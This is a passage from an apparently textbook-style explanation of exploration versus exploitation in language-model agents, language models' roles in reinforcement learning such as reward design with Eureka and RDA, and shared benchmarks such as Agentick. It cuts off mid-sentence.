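An agent with fixed weights can still learn during a task if the harness puts its earlier actions and their results into the prompt. To learn well, it has to divide its choices between trying options it knows little about (*exploration*) and repeating ones that have worked (*exploitation*).

The simplest test of this is the *multi-armed bandit*, a contextual bandit without the context. The agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options without knowing their average rewards. If two options have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, an agent that settles on the worse one earns 0.2 less per choice, on average, than it would with the better one. Its total loss, called regret, grows at a constant rate, reaching 200 after 1,000 choices and 2,000 after 10,000.

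A *greedy* algorithm tries each option once and then always picks the one with the best average payoff so far. If every payoff is 1 or 0, there is a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance that the better option fails on its first try and the worse one succeeds. The algorithm then never tries the better option again, because that option's average stays at 0 while the worse one's stays above 0. These runs alone add about 30 to the expected regret over 1,000 choices and about 300 over 10,000.

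### Two algorithms that keep exploring

*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms give each option a score and pick the highest:

score = average reward so far + c · √(log t / n)

Here t is the total number of choices so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried this option, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose the better option had an unlucky start and gave a reward 4 times in 10 tries, while the worse one gave a reward 45 times in 90. With c at 1, their scores are 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.08 and 0.5 + 0.23 = 0.73, so the agent goes back to the better option. The bonus shrinks when the agent tries an option and slowly grows while the agent picks others, so the agent never permanently stops trying any option.

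UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices made. For these two options, the standard guarantee (with c at √2) limits expected regret to about 277 over 1,000 choices and 553 over a million. Always choosing the worse option would give a regret of 200 and 200,000, respectively, so the guarantee is useless at 1,000 choices but very strong at a million. UCB usually does much better than its guarantee.

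*Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate. It draws a random value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. Suppose one option has succeeded 120 times in 200 tries and another has succeeded once in 2. If all rates were equally likely at the start, the second option has about a 35% chance of getting the higher draw, because its rate is still very uncertain. If it had succeeded 50 times in 100, that chance would fall to about 5%. The algorithm explores less as evidence accumulates, and its regret again grows logarithmically.

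### Learning from rewards in the prompt

*In-context reinforcement learning* uses past actions and rewards in the prompt to change the model's later choices while its weights stay the same. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple version. The model attempts a task and receives a number labelled as a reward. Its next prompt contains all its earlier attempts with their rewards, and an instruction either to try something different or to give its best answer.

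One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and also, under a different prompt, scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. It solved 90% of 100 puzzles within 50 attempts. Best-of-N sampling reached 49%, even with a perfect checker to pick the best answer. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model criticizes its own attempts, reached 47% and 44%.

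Best-of-N depends entirely on coverage, since every attempt has the same odds of success. In-context learning can improve the odds between attempts, and the rewards seem to matter. Performance fell when Song and colleagues set all rewards to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. Asking only for different answers, without showing rewards, also did much worse. But always asking for the best answer did about as well as the full method, so the instruction to explore may have added little.

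Because GPT-4.1 scored its own steps, the Game of 24 result could reflect a better search through what the model already knew. Experiments with external rewards give stronger evidence of learning. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini learned from the environment's own rewards and eventually outperformed the other methods by about 20%. In another test, a model tried to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, guided only by a score. It kept improving over 200 attempts, while Best-of-N soon levelled off.

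The advantage isn't universal. On AIME maths problems, Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode solved 80.0% with this method and 83.3% with Self-Refine.

### Early bandit tests

In the Game of 24, one correct solution is enough. Bandits are harder in one respect, because payoffs are noisy, so the agent has to try an option repeatedly to learn its average payoff.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. They tried 32 versions of the prompt and also varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.

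Only one configuration explored well. It used GPT-4 at temperature 0, with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a table of each button's tries and average reward in place of the raw history. Most of the others had *suffix failures*, in which the agent permanently stops choosing the best button partway through a run. With the most basic prompt, this happened in more than 60% of GPT-4's 500-round runs. A few configurations instead failed by pressing all the buttons about equally often throughout.

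Average reward can hide these failures in short runs. GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB over 100 rounds, even though in half of its ten runs it never pressed the best button during the last 50 rounds. The lucky runs had settled on the best button early and lost no reward to exploring.

When the successful configuration got the raw history instead of the table, suffix failures in the second half of a 200-round run rose from 3% to 12%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw this as a warning for harder tasks, where it is much less clear how to summarize the history.

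### What later tests found

Later results are mixed. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), explicit prompting improved exploration with three and five options, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that thinking before each choice raised models' deliberate exploration to human levels when payoffs were fixed, but not when payoffs changed over time.

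More capable models can still settle on one option too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated each arithmetic question to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt included each peer's record and a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. In 30 runs of 50 questions each, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all tended to send nearly every question to one peer, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others in several tests.

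Always choosing the worse peer gives only 5 fewer correct answers over 50 questions, on average. Reliably telling 60% accuracy from 50% takes about 200 tries of each peer, so no algorithm could have confidently identified the better one in 50 questions, but the models mistakenly acted as though they had.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether Qwen could follow UCB, using two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. They counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

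| Who does what | Locked in to the worse peer | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen decides from the records | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen gets the UCB formula and computes the scores | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| A calculator computes the scores and Qwen chooses | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB chooses without Qwen | 0% | 9.8 |

Much of this small model's difficulty was therefore in calculating the scores, which a tool can do. But choosing the highest score is then trivial, so Qwen adds nothing to UCB.

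### Training models to explore

Another remedy is to train the model on bandit problems, then freeze its weights while it faces new ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Greedy Wins* with Qwen 2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained some copies to imitate worked UCB calculations and others by RL, with a reward based on the payoff received, how good the chosen option was on average, or whether the choice matched UCB's.

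The table shows results for the 7B model over 64 runs of 300 choices among five options. Training runs had lasted only 50 choices.

| Agent | Average reward | Chose the best option | Never chose it in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Imitating UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| RL on payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| RL on the option's average | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
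| RL on matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Training clearly raised the average reward, and with it came runs in which the agent gave up on the best option, something the untrained model never did. The numbers are small, since 9.4% is six runs and UCB itself had three. But the reasoning that the model wrote while it chose supports the same conclusion. After RL on matching UCB, it nearly always cited a formula with a changed bonus:

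bonus = c · √(log(n + 1) / n)

The total number of choices, t, has disappeared. Take an option the agent has tried three times, with c at 0.5. UCB's bonus for it rises from 0.50 after 20 choices to 0.69 after 300 if the agent ignores it, while the learned bonus stays at 0.34. If the option looked bad after three tries, nothing brings the agent back to it. (The model made arithmetic mistakes and didn't follow even this formula strictly.)

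Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the training signal. Late in a run, UCB mostly picks the option with the best average, so a model can get most of the reward for matching UCB by being greedy. The short training runs probably contributed too, because over 50 choices the greedy algorithm did as well on average as UCB, with both averaging 0.91.

### When option names mislead

UCB doesn't use the options' names, but a language model reads them. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options that always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Because the rewards had no noise, trying each option once was enough to find the best.

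They named the options with ranks such as "Highest", with descriptions that hinted at their value, with positive and negative adjectives, or with random characters. In the misleading version, they swapped the names of the best and worst options. The table shows regret on a clothing recommendation task, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB's regret was 0.15.

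| Names | Qwen3-32B, helpful → misleading | OLMo-3.1-32B, helpful → misleading | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, helpful → misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 0.01 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.15 → 0.22 |
| Descriptions | 0.04 → 0.86 | 0.07 → 0.91 | 0.07 → 0.56 |
| Adjectives | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.10 → 0.90 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Random characters | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

With helpful names, Qwen and OLMo beat UCB because they chose the best option from the start. With misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst option every time, so it never observed the others' higher rewards. Gemini usually tried all three, but descriptions misled it too. A jump from 0.00 to 1.00 is not due to chance, but the smaller differences may be, because each condition had only ten runs.

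The models generally explored much more when Austin and colleagues made the payoffs negative (−25, −50 and −75) but kept the gaps between options the same. A warning that names could mislead usually reduced regret when they did and increased it when they were helpful, but the warning didn't indicate which was the case.

### Adding exploration without training

Raising the temperature makes a model's words more varied, but not necessarily its actions. "Open the door" and "try opening the door" are the same move in a game. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, vary the actions instead. In their method, the model first decides whether to explore. If so, it lists 20 possible actions, and the software removes any that it has already tried in the same situation. The software then scores the rest by how probable the model finds their wording, with a small deduction if the probability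 varies a lot from token to token. It picks action a with probability proportional to

e^(λ · score(a))

When λ is 0, all the remaining actions are equally likely. If two actions score 0.8 and 0.6, the first gets 73% of the probability when λ is 5 and over 99.9% when λ is 40.

Gurjar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B on 500 rounds of the five-button bandit that Krishnamurthy and colleagues had used. In this test, λ rose from 0 to 40 on a fixed schedule.

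| Method | Regret | Never chose the best button in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| DORA Explorer | 28.7 | 0% |
| Llama at temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48.5 | 46.5% |
| Llama at temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% |

Pressing buttons at random would give an average regret of 80, so Llama at temperature 0 did worse than chance. DORA Explorer did much better, but the schedule controlled when it explored. The result shows that the model can use evidence when something else makes it explore.

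The text games are a better test because the model sets λ itself. In TextWorld, where the player finds ingredients and follows recipes, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 31.4% with ReAct, a common prompting method, and 45.4% with DORA Explorer. In these games, Llama-3.1 8B repeated an action in the same situation 185 times with DORA Explorer and over 600 times with ordinary prompting. Raising the temperature to 1.5 cut Llama's score to zero, mostly because it produced invalid commands.

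The gains depend on the game. In TextWorldExpress, a faster version with stricter commands, the same Llama model scored 60.4% with ReAct and 52.9% with DORA Explorer. Scores on Jericho, a set of long adventure games written by people, stayed below 6% with every method. The technique also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### How far bandit results apply to real tasks

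Many agent tasks offer few chances to repeat a choice. Suppose an agent has one method that works 60% of the time and an untried one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With three attempts left, sticking with the known method yields 1.80 successes on average, while trying the new one first yields 1.78. With four attempts, trying the new one first is better, averaging 2.43 successes against 2.40. An agent that looks greedy in a 500-round bandit may therefore be behaving sensibly on a task it will attempt only twice.

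The number of repetitions can still be large across tasks. A company's agents may choose between the same two search tools thousands of times a day, and settling on the worse one then produces exactly the steady loss in the opening example. Agents that delegate work to other agents face a similar choice. But if the harness keeps the records, it can run UCB itself, so these cases don't require the language model to explore well. (The next section looks at systems that combine a language model with an RL learner.)

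Harmful errors are a more serious limitation. UCB starts by trying every option, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is a missed reward but not when an option deletes a customer's database. Regret can include such a loss as a large number, but UCB has to cause the loss to learn about it.

Real agents can often gather information before they commit to a decision, such as by reading a file or running a test in a copy of the system. A standard bandit has no such actions. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that includes them. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player gets 2 to 15 presses to gather information, then has to name the biased button.

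This design separates choosing what to test from drawing a conclusion. Longer reasoning reduced models' loss of success from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced the loss from badly chosen presses by only 3.0 points. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as the 46 people who completed the test, but every model chose presses less well than the people did. This may be the most relevant of the bandit-like results for agents, since much of their work is deciding what to look at next.

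Prior knowledge makes bandit scores harder to interpret. Giving the arms random names isolates exploration, but it also removes the prior knowledge that is the main reason to use a language model. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on simulated film recommendations. When the reward was a simple function of numbers, linear UCB beat the language-model methods. When the reward depended on features of the text, the best language-model method had a regret of 2.6, against 10.2 for linear UCB. On other text tasks, ordinary bandit algorithms did as well as language models or better, at a fraction of the cost, once a separate program had turned the text into numbers.

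A coding agent's prior beliefs are usually useful, since the file named in an error message often does contain the bug. But the agent may keep its first explanation even after the evidence contradicts it. According to *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), agents on long research, software and web tasks sometimes settle early on one interpretation and follow it for the rest of the run. The study runs the same task several times and measures how similar the model's internal activity is across runs at a given step. High similarity suggests that the model has settled on an interpretation, but it doesn't show whether that interpretation is correct. In a bandit test, the experimenter knows which option is best and can therefore check whether the model has settled on the right one.

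## What can language models contribute to reinforcement learning?

The robot in the corridor starts training without the information that chargers are useful and stairwells are dangerous. A language model can supply both facts, because people have written a great deal about chargers and stairs. Researchers add such knowledge to ordinary RL systems at four points in the learning loop.

| The language model supplies | Where it enters the loop | Cost of an error |
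|---|---|---|
| Suggestions of promising actions | The choice of action, mostly early in training | Attempts wasted on poor actions |
| A reward function | The score after each action | The learner may master the wrong task |
| Predictions of what an action will do | Planning, or practice without the real environment | Plans that fail in reality |
| Tasks or environments | Before an attempt begins | Practice that teaches nothing useful |

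*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts early studies in a similar way. In those where a language model helped train an RL learner, the model shaped the reward, generated goals or contributed to the policy.

### Guiding the search

*Exploration with Foundation Models* tested language models as agents on their own before combining one with an RL learner. On a 5-by-5 grid, four models reached the reward in 95 to 100% of episodes when the prompt gave its location. When the reward was on an unknown random square, they reached it in 27 to 86% of episodes, depending on the model and prompt. The models often returned to squares they had already searched. A version of PPO with memory eventually learned to solve the unknown-location version.

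The same study gave GPT-4o screenshots from seven Atari games in which rewards are rare. With no training, it scored 21 points in Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road. The RL algorithm Rainbow scored 8 after 250,000 steps and 32 after 2.5 million. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o identified the key as its goal but couldn't time its moves and scored 0. The study calls this a "knowing-doing gap".

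The hybrid combines PPO with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, so that each does what it is better at. PPO plays the game, but the model occasionally takes over for a fixed number of steps. PPO then continues learning from where the model stopped. Over 100,000 steps in Freeway, the hybrid learned much faster than PPO alone and faster than PPO with a bonus for unfamiliar screens.

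The researchers chose Freeway because they already knew the model's strategy of moving up continually was right and easy to carry out. They present the result as a possible upper bound and expect much smaller gains where the advice is less reliable. The hybrid also needs more computation per step. Other designs control the advice more finely. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025), a vision-language model suggests alternative actions at chosen training steps, and a separate weight sets how much these suggestions affect the policy.

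### Writing the reward

A reward of 1 for success is easy to write but may give a robot nothing to learn from for a very long time. Engineers therefore add terms for partial progress, and usually tune them by trial and error. The problem is to find a reward function R that makes this as large as possible:

F( A(R) )

A(R) is the policy that RL training produces from the reward function R, and F is the designer's own measure of how well that policy does the task. R and F differ because R has to be easy to learn from, while F only has to measure performance correctly.

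Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 do the trial and error. Eureka works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function.
2. It writes 16 reward functions independently, as short Python programs. Some may crash, but if half did, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 1 in 65,536.
3. PPO trains a policy with each working reward function.
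4. Eureka scores the policies with F and keeps the reward function behind the best one.
5. GPT-4 receives that function and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

Each run had five rounds, and Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, so one task could take 400 training runs. A typical reward function for turning an object in a robot hand added 0.5 times a term for the right rotation and 0.3 times a term for keeping a fingertip close, then subtracted 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast.

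*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows a real round of Eureka with eight candidate reward programs for a task where a robot arm presses a button. All eight ran without errors, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst produced one that never succeeded. Because programs written by the same model from the same prompt can vary this much, Eureka trains with every candidate instead of relying on GPT-4's first attempt.

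Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. Much of this came from search, because Eureka could select among dozens of candidates using the same measure that decided the final comparison. The human rewards also had an advantage, since the PPO settings had been tuned for them. Feedback helped Eureka too. Two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first attempts, and scores on nine of the tasks fell by an average of 28.6% when GPT-4 saw only F and not the record of separate terms.

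But Eureka can't work without F. It can refine a reward but can't define good performance by itself, as *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out.

### Watching the trained robot

F may also leave out part of what the designer wants. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to walk to a package, keep both hands on it and push it to a target. F measures only whether the package arrives, and the humanoid trained on Eureka's rewards learned to throw it.

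*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduces RDA, a system that uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks, score videos of the trained policy on each subtask and explain what went wrong. In one round, GPT-5 detected that the robot was leaning on the package with its torso. It rewrote the reward so that forward movement counted only in proportion to the weaker hand's contact, which meant the robot earned nothing for moving the package unless both hands were touching it.

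The table compares RDA with Eureka, which used the same model and computing budget, and with the benchmarks' hand-written rewards. For the instruction score, GPT-4.1 rated how closely the behavior in videos followed the instruction.

| Reward written by | 12 tabletop tasks: instruction score | 12 tabletop tasks: success | 4 humanoid tasks: instruction score | 4 humanoid tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
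| Human experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

RDA's main advantage over Eureka is therefore in how the humanoid does the task, since the humanoid succeeds no more often with RDA. The instruction score needs some caution because RDA selected its rewards using one OpenAI model's assessment of the videos and another OpenAI model graded the result, so the two may miss the same faults.

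*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such methods with equal training budgets. REvolve, which keeps a population of candidate rewards, did best on three of four groups of tasks, and RDA did best on the humanoid group. The other differences were mostly too small or inconsistent to rank the methods. The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately. Only four clearly helped, including summarizing the feedback and keeping the best policy found during a training run instead of the last. They then added a few simple choices to RDA, after trying only 24 combinations on four tasks. The two resulting methods ranked first and second overall, and still did when the researchers excluded the tasks used in development.

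But high scores often went with strange behavior. Nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the two human raters, both authors, judged all nine unnatural. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the simulated arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Two raters is a small panel, but a robot that presses this hard is clearly unacceptable. Force is hard to see in a video, so a model that judges behavior from video may miss it too. The researchers recommend giving the model the relevant measurements along with the images.

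### Predicting what an action will do

A *world model* predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. An RL learner can use a good world model to compare plans or practise without acting in the real environment. A language model can serve as a rough world model, since it can often predict that a dropped glass will break or that deleting a file will make a program fail.

Small errors add up over a long plan. If each prediction is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the model gets all 40 steps of a 40-step plan right only about 45% of the time. A learner that optimizes against the predictions may also find plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

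It is safer to use the predictions for one decision and then check the result. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) does this for a realistic racing game. The language model received the names and descriptions of the game's variables but no code for its physics, so it had to predict which behavior a reward would encourage from what it had learned about cars and racing. The policies trained in the actual game.

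In 3 of 10 runs, the final driver placed better on average than GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained with rewards that experts had refined over years. All 10 drivers stayed within limits on collisions and leaving the track. In these runs, a person commented on the best driver after each round. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three drivers stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. Another model chose the best driver in each round without a measure like F. It agreed with human judges 74% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 79% of the time. Its agreement with them was only 63% when it had video without driving data.

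Berdica and colleagues use predictions of reward alone. Their algorithm, LLMP-UCB, asks a language model several times how much reward each action will bring. It then picks the action with the highest value of

mean prediction + β · standard deviation of the predictions

With β at 1, an action with predictions of 4, 6 and 8 scores 6 + 1.6 = 7.6, and one with three predictions of 7 scores 7.0, so the agent tries the less certain action. On five of six kinds of reward, the better of the algorithm's two versions had lower regret than a language model choosing actions directly. But the bonus measures how much the model's answers vary, not how little evidence it has, so an action gets no bonus if the model keeps giving the same wrong prediction for it.

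### Generating tasks

An RL learner also needs tasks of the right difficulty, which for GRPO means tasks that the model sometimes solves. A language model could write easier versions of a task that is too hard, and researchers could use the learner's measured success rate to choose which to keep. Each new task needs a reliable checker, though, or training will teach the learner to satisfy a faulty one.

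Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated hand that spins a pen, shows how much intermediate tasks can matter. GPT-4 wrote the reward, but Ma, Liang and colleagues chose the two stages of training. They first trained the hand to turn the pen to random positions and then to follow the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row. Policies trained on only one of the stages couldn't complete a single spin.

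Language models now do parts of this job as well. RDA writes its own subtasks and revises them after observing the robot. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), DrEureka automates *domain randomization*, which varies simulator conditions such as friction so that a policy will still work on a real robot. The same paper presents an alternative to Eureka that runs one robot trial after each call to the language model instead of a full training run. This method adapts faster but performs worse on tasks that benefit from large-scale RL.

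### When a cheaper learner is enough

All these methods add the computation of running a large model to that of RL, and sometimes the large model isn't needed. Berdica and colleagues propose a two-step test for contextual bandits. The first step is to ask whether predicting the reward requires a judgment about meaning, such as whether a film's description fits a viewer's request. If the reward depends only on numbers, an ordinary bandit algorithm should be enough. In their simulated film recommendations, an ordinary algorithm either beat the best language-model method or came within about 5% of its regret on all three non-linear numerical rewards.

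If the answer isn't clear, they recommend turning the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers in which similar texts get similar values, and running linear UCB on it. With 2 to 16 numbers per text, the algorithm learned quickly, but its accuracy soon stopped rising. With up to 768 numbers, it learned more slowly but became more accurate. If linear UCB with a short or medium-length embedding levels off near the language model's accuracy, the language model isn't worth paying for. The method worked well for sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, some as similar as a declined card payment and a declined cash withdrawal.

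The test takes little work, but it does require running the language model on at least a sample to know what accuracy to aim for. It also covers only one-step decisions. In a task with many steps, a language model might still help by finding a first success that an ordinary learner would take too long to reach.

### What a wrong prior costs

In the same film experiments, a language model without any feedback did worse than random choice on two of the six kinds of reward. Its regret was 181 on one, compared with 130 for random choice, and 885 on the other, compared with 568. The model's prior was misleading in these cases, but a modest amount of experience corrected it. When the prompt included past results, regret fell to 36 and 303.

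How much experience this takes depends on how strongly the learner holds the prior. Suppose an agent knows that one method works 60% of the time, and a language model claims that another works 90% of the time when the true figure is 50%. The agent could count this claim as 10 imaginary tries with 9 successes. After n real tries, its average estimate is

(9 + 0.5n) / (10 + n)

which takes 30 tries to fall to 60%. If the agent counts the claim as 100 imaginary tries, it takes 300. Each try of the worse method loses a tenth of a success on average, so the weaker prior costs about 3 successes and the stronger one about 30. A prior that is too pessimistic about the best method can cost more, because a greedy agent never tries that method and so never finds out. UCB's bonus for rarely tried options guards against this.

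Another remedy is to phase out the advice. If a language model makes 10% of the choices forever and each loses 0.2 on average, the loss over 10,000 choices is 200. If it makes choice number t with probability 1/t, it makes about 10 of the 10,000, and the loss is about 2. Berdica and colleagues describe a similar earlier method that starts with a language model's guidance and gradually switches to an ordinary bandit algorithm.

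Rewards for progress need a different safeguard. Suppose a language model wrongly thinks that square 2 of the corridor is a good place to be, and the reward function pays 0.8 for each visit. The robot can then earn more by shuttling between squares 2 and 3 than by going to the charger. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of the following form never changes which policy is best:

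γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ is any guess at how good each state is, set to 0 where the attempt ends. If γ is 1 and Φ is 0.8 for square 2 and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains 0.8 when it enters square 2 and loses 0.8 when it leaves. Every complete attempt from square 3 earns a total bonus of 0, so the charger is still the best destination. The bad guess may still draw the robot left early in training and slow learning, but it can't make the stairs or the shuttling worthwhile. Eureka's free-form rewards don't have this guarantee.

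*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the separate terms of a reward function in a pool. It scores each term by combining the language model's assessment of it with how closely the term tracked real performance during training. A UCB bonus, borrowed from bandit theory, makes rarely used terms more likely to be tried again. If every new version performs clearly worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool. On 17 robot tasks, this beat strong earlier methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation, with fewer sudden drops in performance between rounds.

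In these reward-writing systems, a bad idea from the language model usually wastes only a training run, because the systems keep or discard ideas based on measured performance. This protection depends on measuring the right thing. No bonus formula or rollback would have stopped the robot that pressed too hard on the patient's arm, because it scored well on the benchmark.

### Pretraining or experience?

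Researchers also disagree more broadly about how much an RL system should rely on human knowledge. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating human data can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn over long periods from their own actions, with rewards based on measured consequences in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, describes this as a move beyond learning solely from human data.

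In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also argued that they have no goal in the world that could make one answer better than another, and that in ordinary use they don't learn from the results of their actions. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he had argued that general methods that improve with more computing tend to beat methods built on human intuition.

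In the 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Yao divides RL into algorithms, environments and priors, and writes that researchers long concentrated on algorithms while treating the other two as fixed or minimal. Yao argues that priors turned out to matter most, because fairly simple RL algorithms worked on a wide range of tasks once language pretraining had supplied the priors and models could reason before acting.

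AlphaGo's history supports Silver and Sutton's view, since its successor AlphaGo Zero became stronger without training on any human games. But games suit RL unusually well, and language models have so far still relied on human data. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on human text.

Some replies to Sutton dispute the idea of a blank slate. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that evolution shapes animals' brains before they learn anything, and he described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. Patel replied that imitation and RL complement each other, since a model that has learned from people can get the occasional successes that RL needs.

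Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's base model barrier makes Patel's point precise: it limits learning from final rewards when the starting model's answers are no better than guesses. The barrier is also compatible with Silver and Sutton's view, because rewarding each correct step removes it. How much it limits an agent in practice depends largely on whether the agent gets frequent, informative feedback, such as thermometer readings or test results, or only a single evaluation at the end of a long project.

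Yao's claim about algorithms also needs qualifying, because the algorithm still affects how much pretrained knowledge survives. Huang and colleagues showed that policy gradient training can destroy a good prior that resetting the reference would have preserved.

The results on reward design partly support both sides. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes them as two modest examples of Sutton's lesson, because automated search beat hand-written rewards and also improved the search procedure itself. But the search relied on programs written by pretrained models, which could produce a plausible reward function before any robot had collected experience.

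Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn from their own actions is harder to answer. In Eureka, GPT-4 could write better rewards from round to round because its prompt included the earlier results, but it would have started the next task no better at designing rewards than before.

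## Can both kinds of agent be tested on the same benchmarks?

RL researchers usually measure how fast an agent improves with experience. On Atari, a collection of old video games that became RL's standard test, they typically plot the agent's score against the number of steps it has played. bsuite, a set of 23 small experiments, separately tests parts of learning such as exploration, credit assignment and memory. People who build LLM agents usually test a finished agent instead. SWE-bench measures whether an agent fixes each of a set of real bugs, and the agent's weights don't change between bugs.

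The same agents can rank differently under these two approaches. In the Freeway experiment from the previous section, the untrained GPT-4o beat the RL algorithm Rainbow early in Rainbow's training but lost to it later.

The ranking that matters depends on how often the agent will repeat the task. Suppose one agent always succeeds 60% of the time, while a learner starts at 0%, improves steadily to 90% over 1,000 attempts, and then stays there. After those 1,000 attempts, the learner has succeeded about 450 times and the fixed agent about 600. The learner catches up after about 1,500 attempts. A company that needs the task done 100 times should choose the fixed agent, even though the learner would eventually have a higher success rate.

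### How the environments separated

The two fields also test their agents in increasingly different environments. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, analyzed 2,183 papers, largely with automated methods, and concluded that RL environments have split into two "ecosystems". Environments for LLM agents, such as websites and medical questions, mostly require deduction from what the model already knows, while the others mostly require planning, search and generalization within one domain.

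The topics of RL research outside language models have also changed. Robotics and continuous control fell from 30.4% of papers in 2015–2019 to 15.9% since 2020, and games fell from 12.6% to 3.0%. Optimization and operations, such as routing deliveries or managing a power grid, now make up 48.6%. These are shares, so the number of papers on games may have fallen much less. The papers were also classified automatically, so the general direction is more reliable than the exact percentages.

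An agent that balances a power grid and one that fixes bugs have no task in common, so researchers have to build a shared test to compare the two kinds of agent. The main attempts so far all use games, because software can present a game as text, images or numbers. But games are now a small part of RL outside language models, and few people deploy LLM agents to play them, so a good score is only limited evidence of how well an agent would do either field's usual work.

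### How Agentick works

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) has 37 tasks on small two-dimensional grids for comparing the two kinds of agent. In one task, the agent has to pick up a gold key, open a gold door, and then do the same with a red key and door to reach its goal. Each task has four difficulty levels, and the software generates a new layout for every episode.

The tasks fall into six categories:

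| Category | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 8 | Finding a way through a maze |
| Planning | 9 | Pushing boxes onto targets |
| Reasoning | 8 | Switching off lights that affect their neighbours |
| Memory | 4 | Repeating a sequence of positions |
| Generalization | 3 | Working out a rule from demonstrations |
| Multi-agent | 5 | Herding sheep into a pen |

The software can present each situation as a grid of text characters, an English description, a structured list of objects and positions, an image, or arrays of numbers. An RL agent can therefore learn from images while a language model reads text, and both have the same rules and possible actions.

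Rewards differ between tasks, so Agentick converts them to an *oracle-normalized score*:

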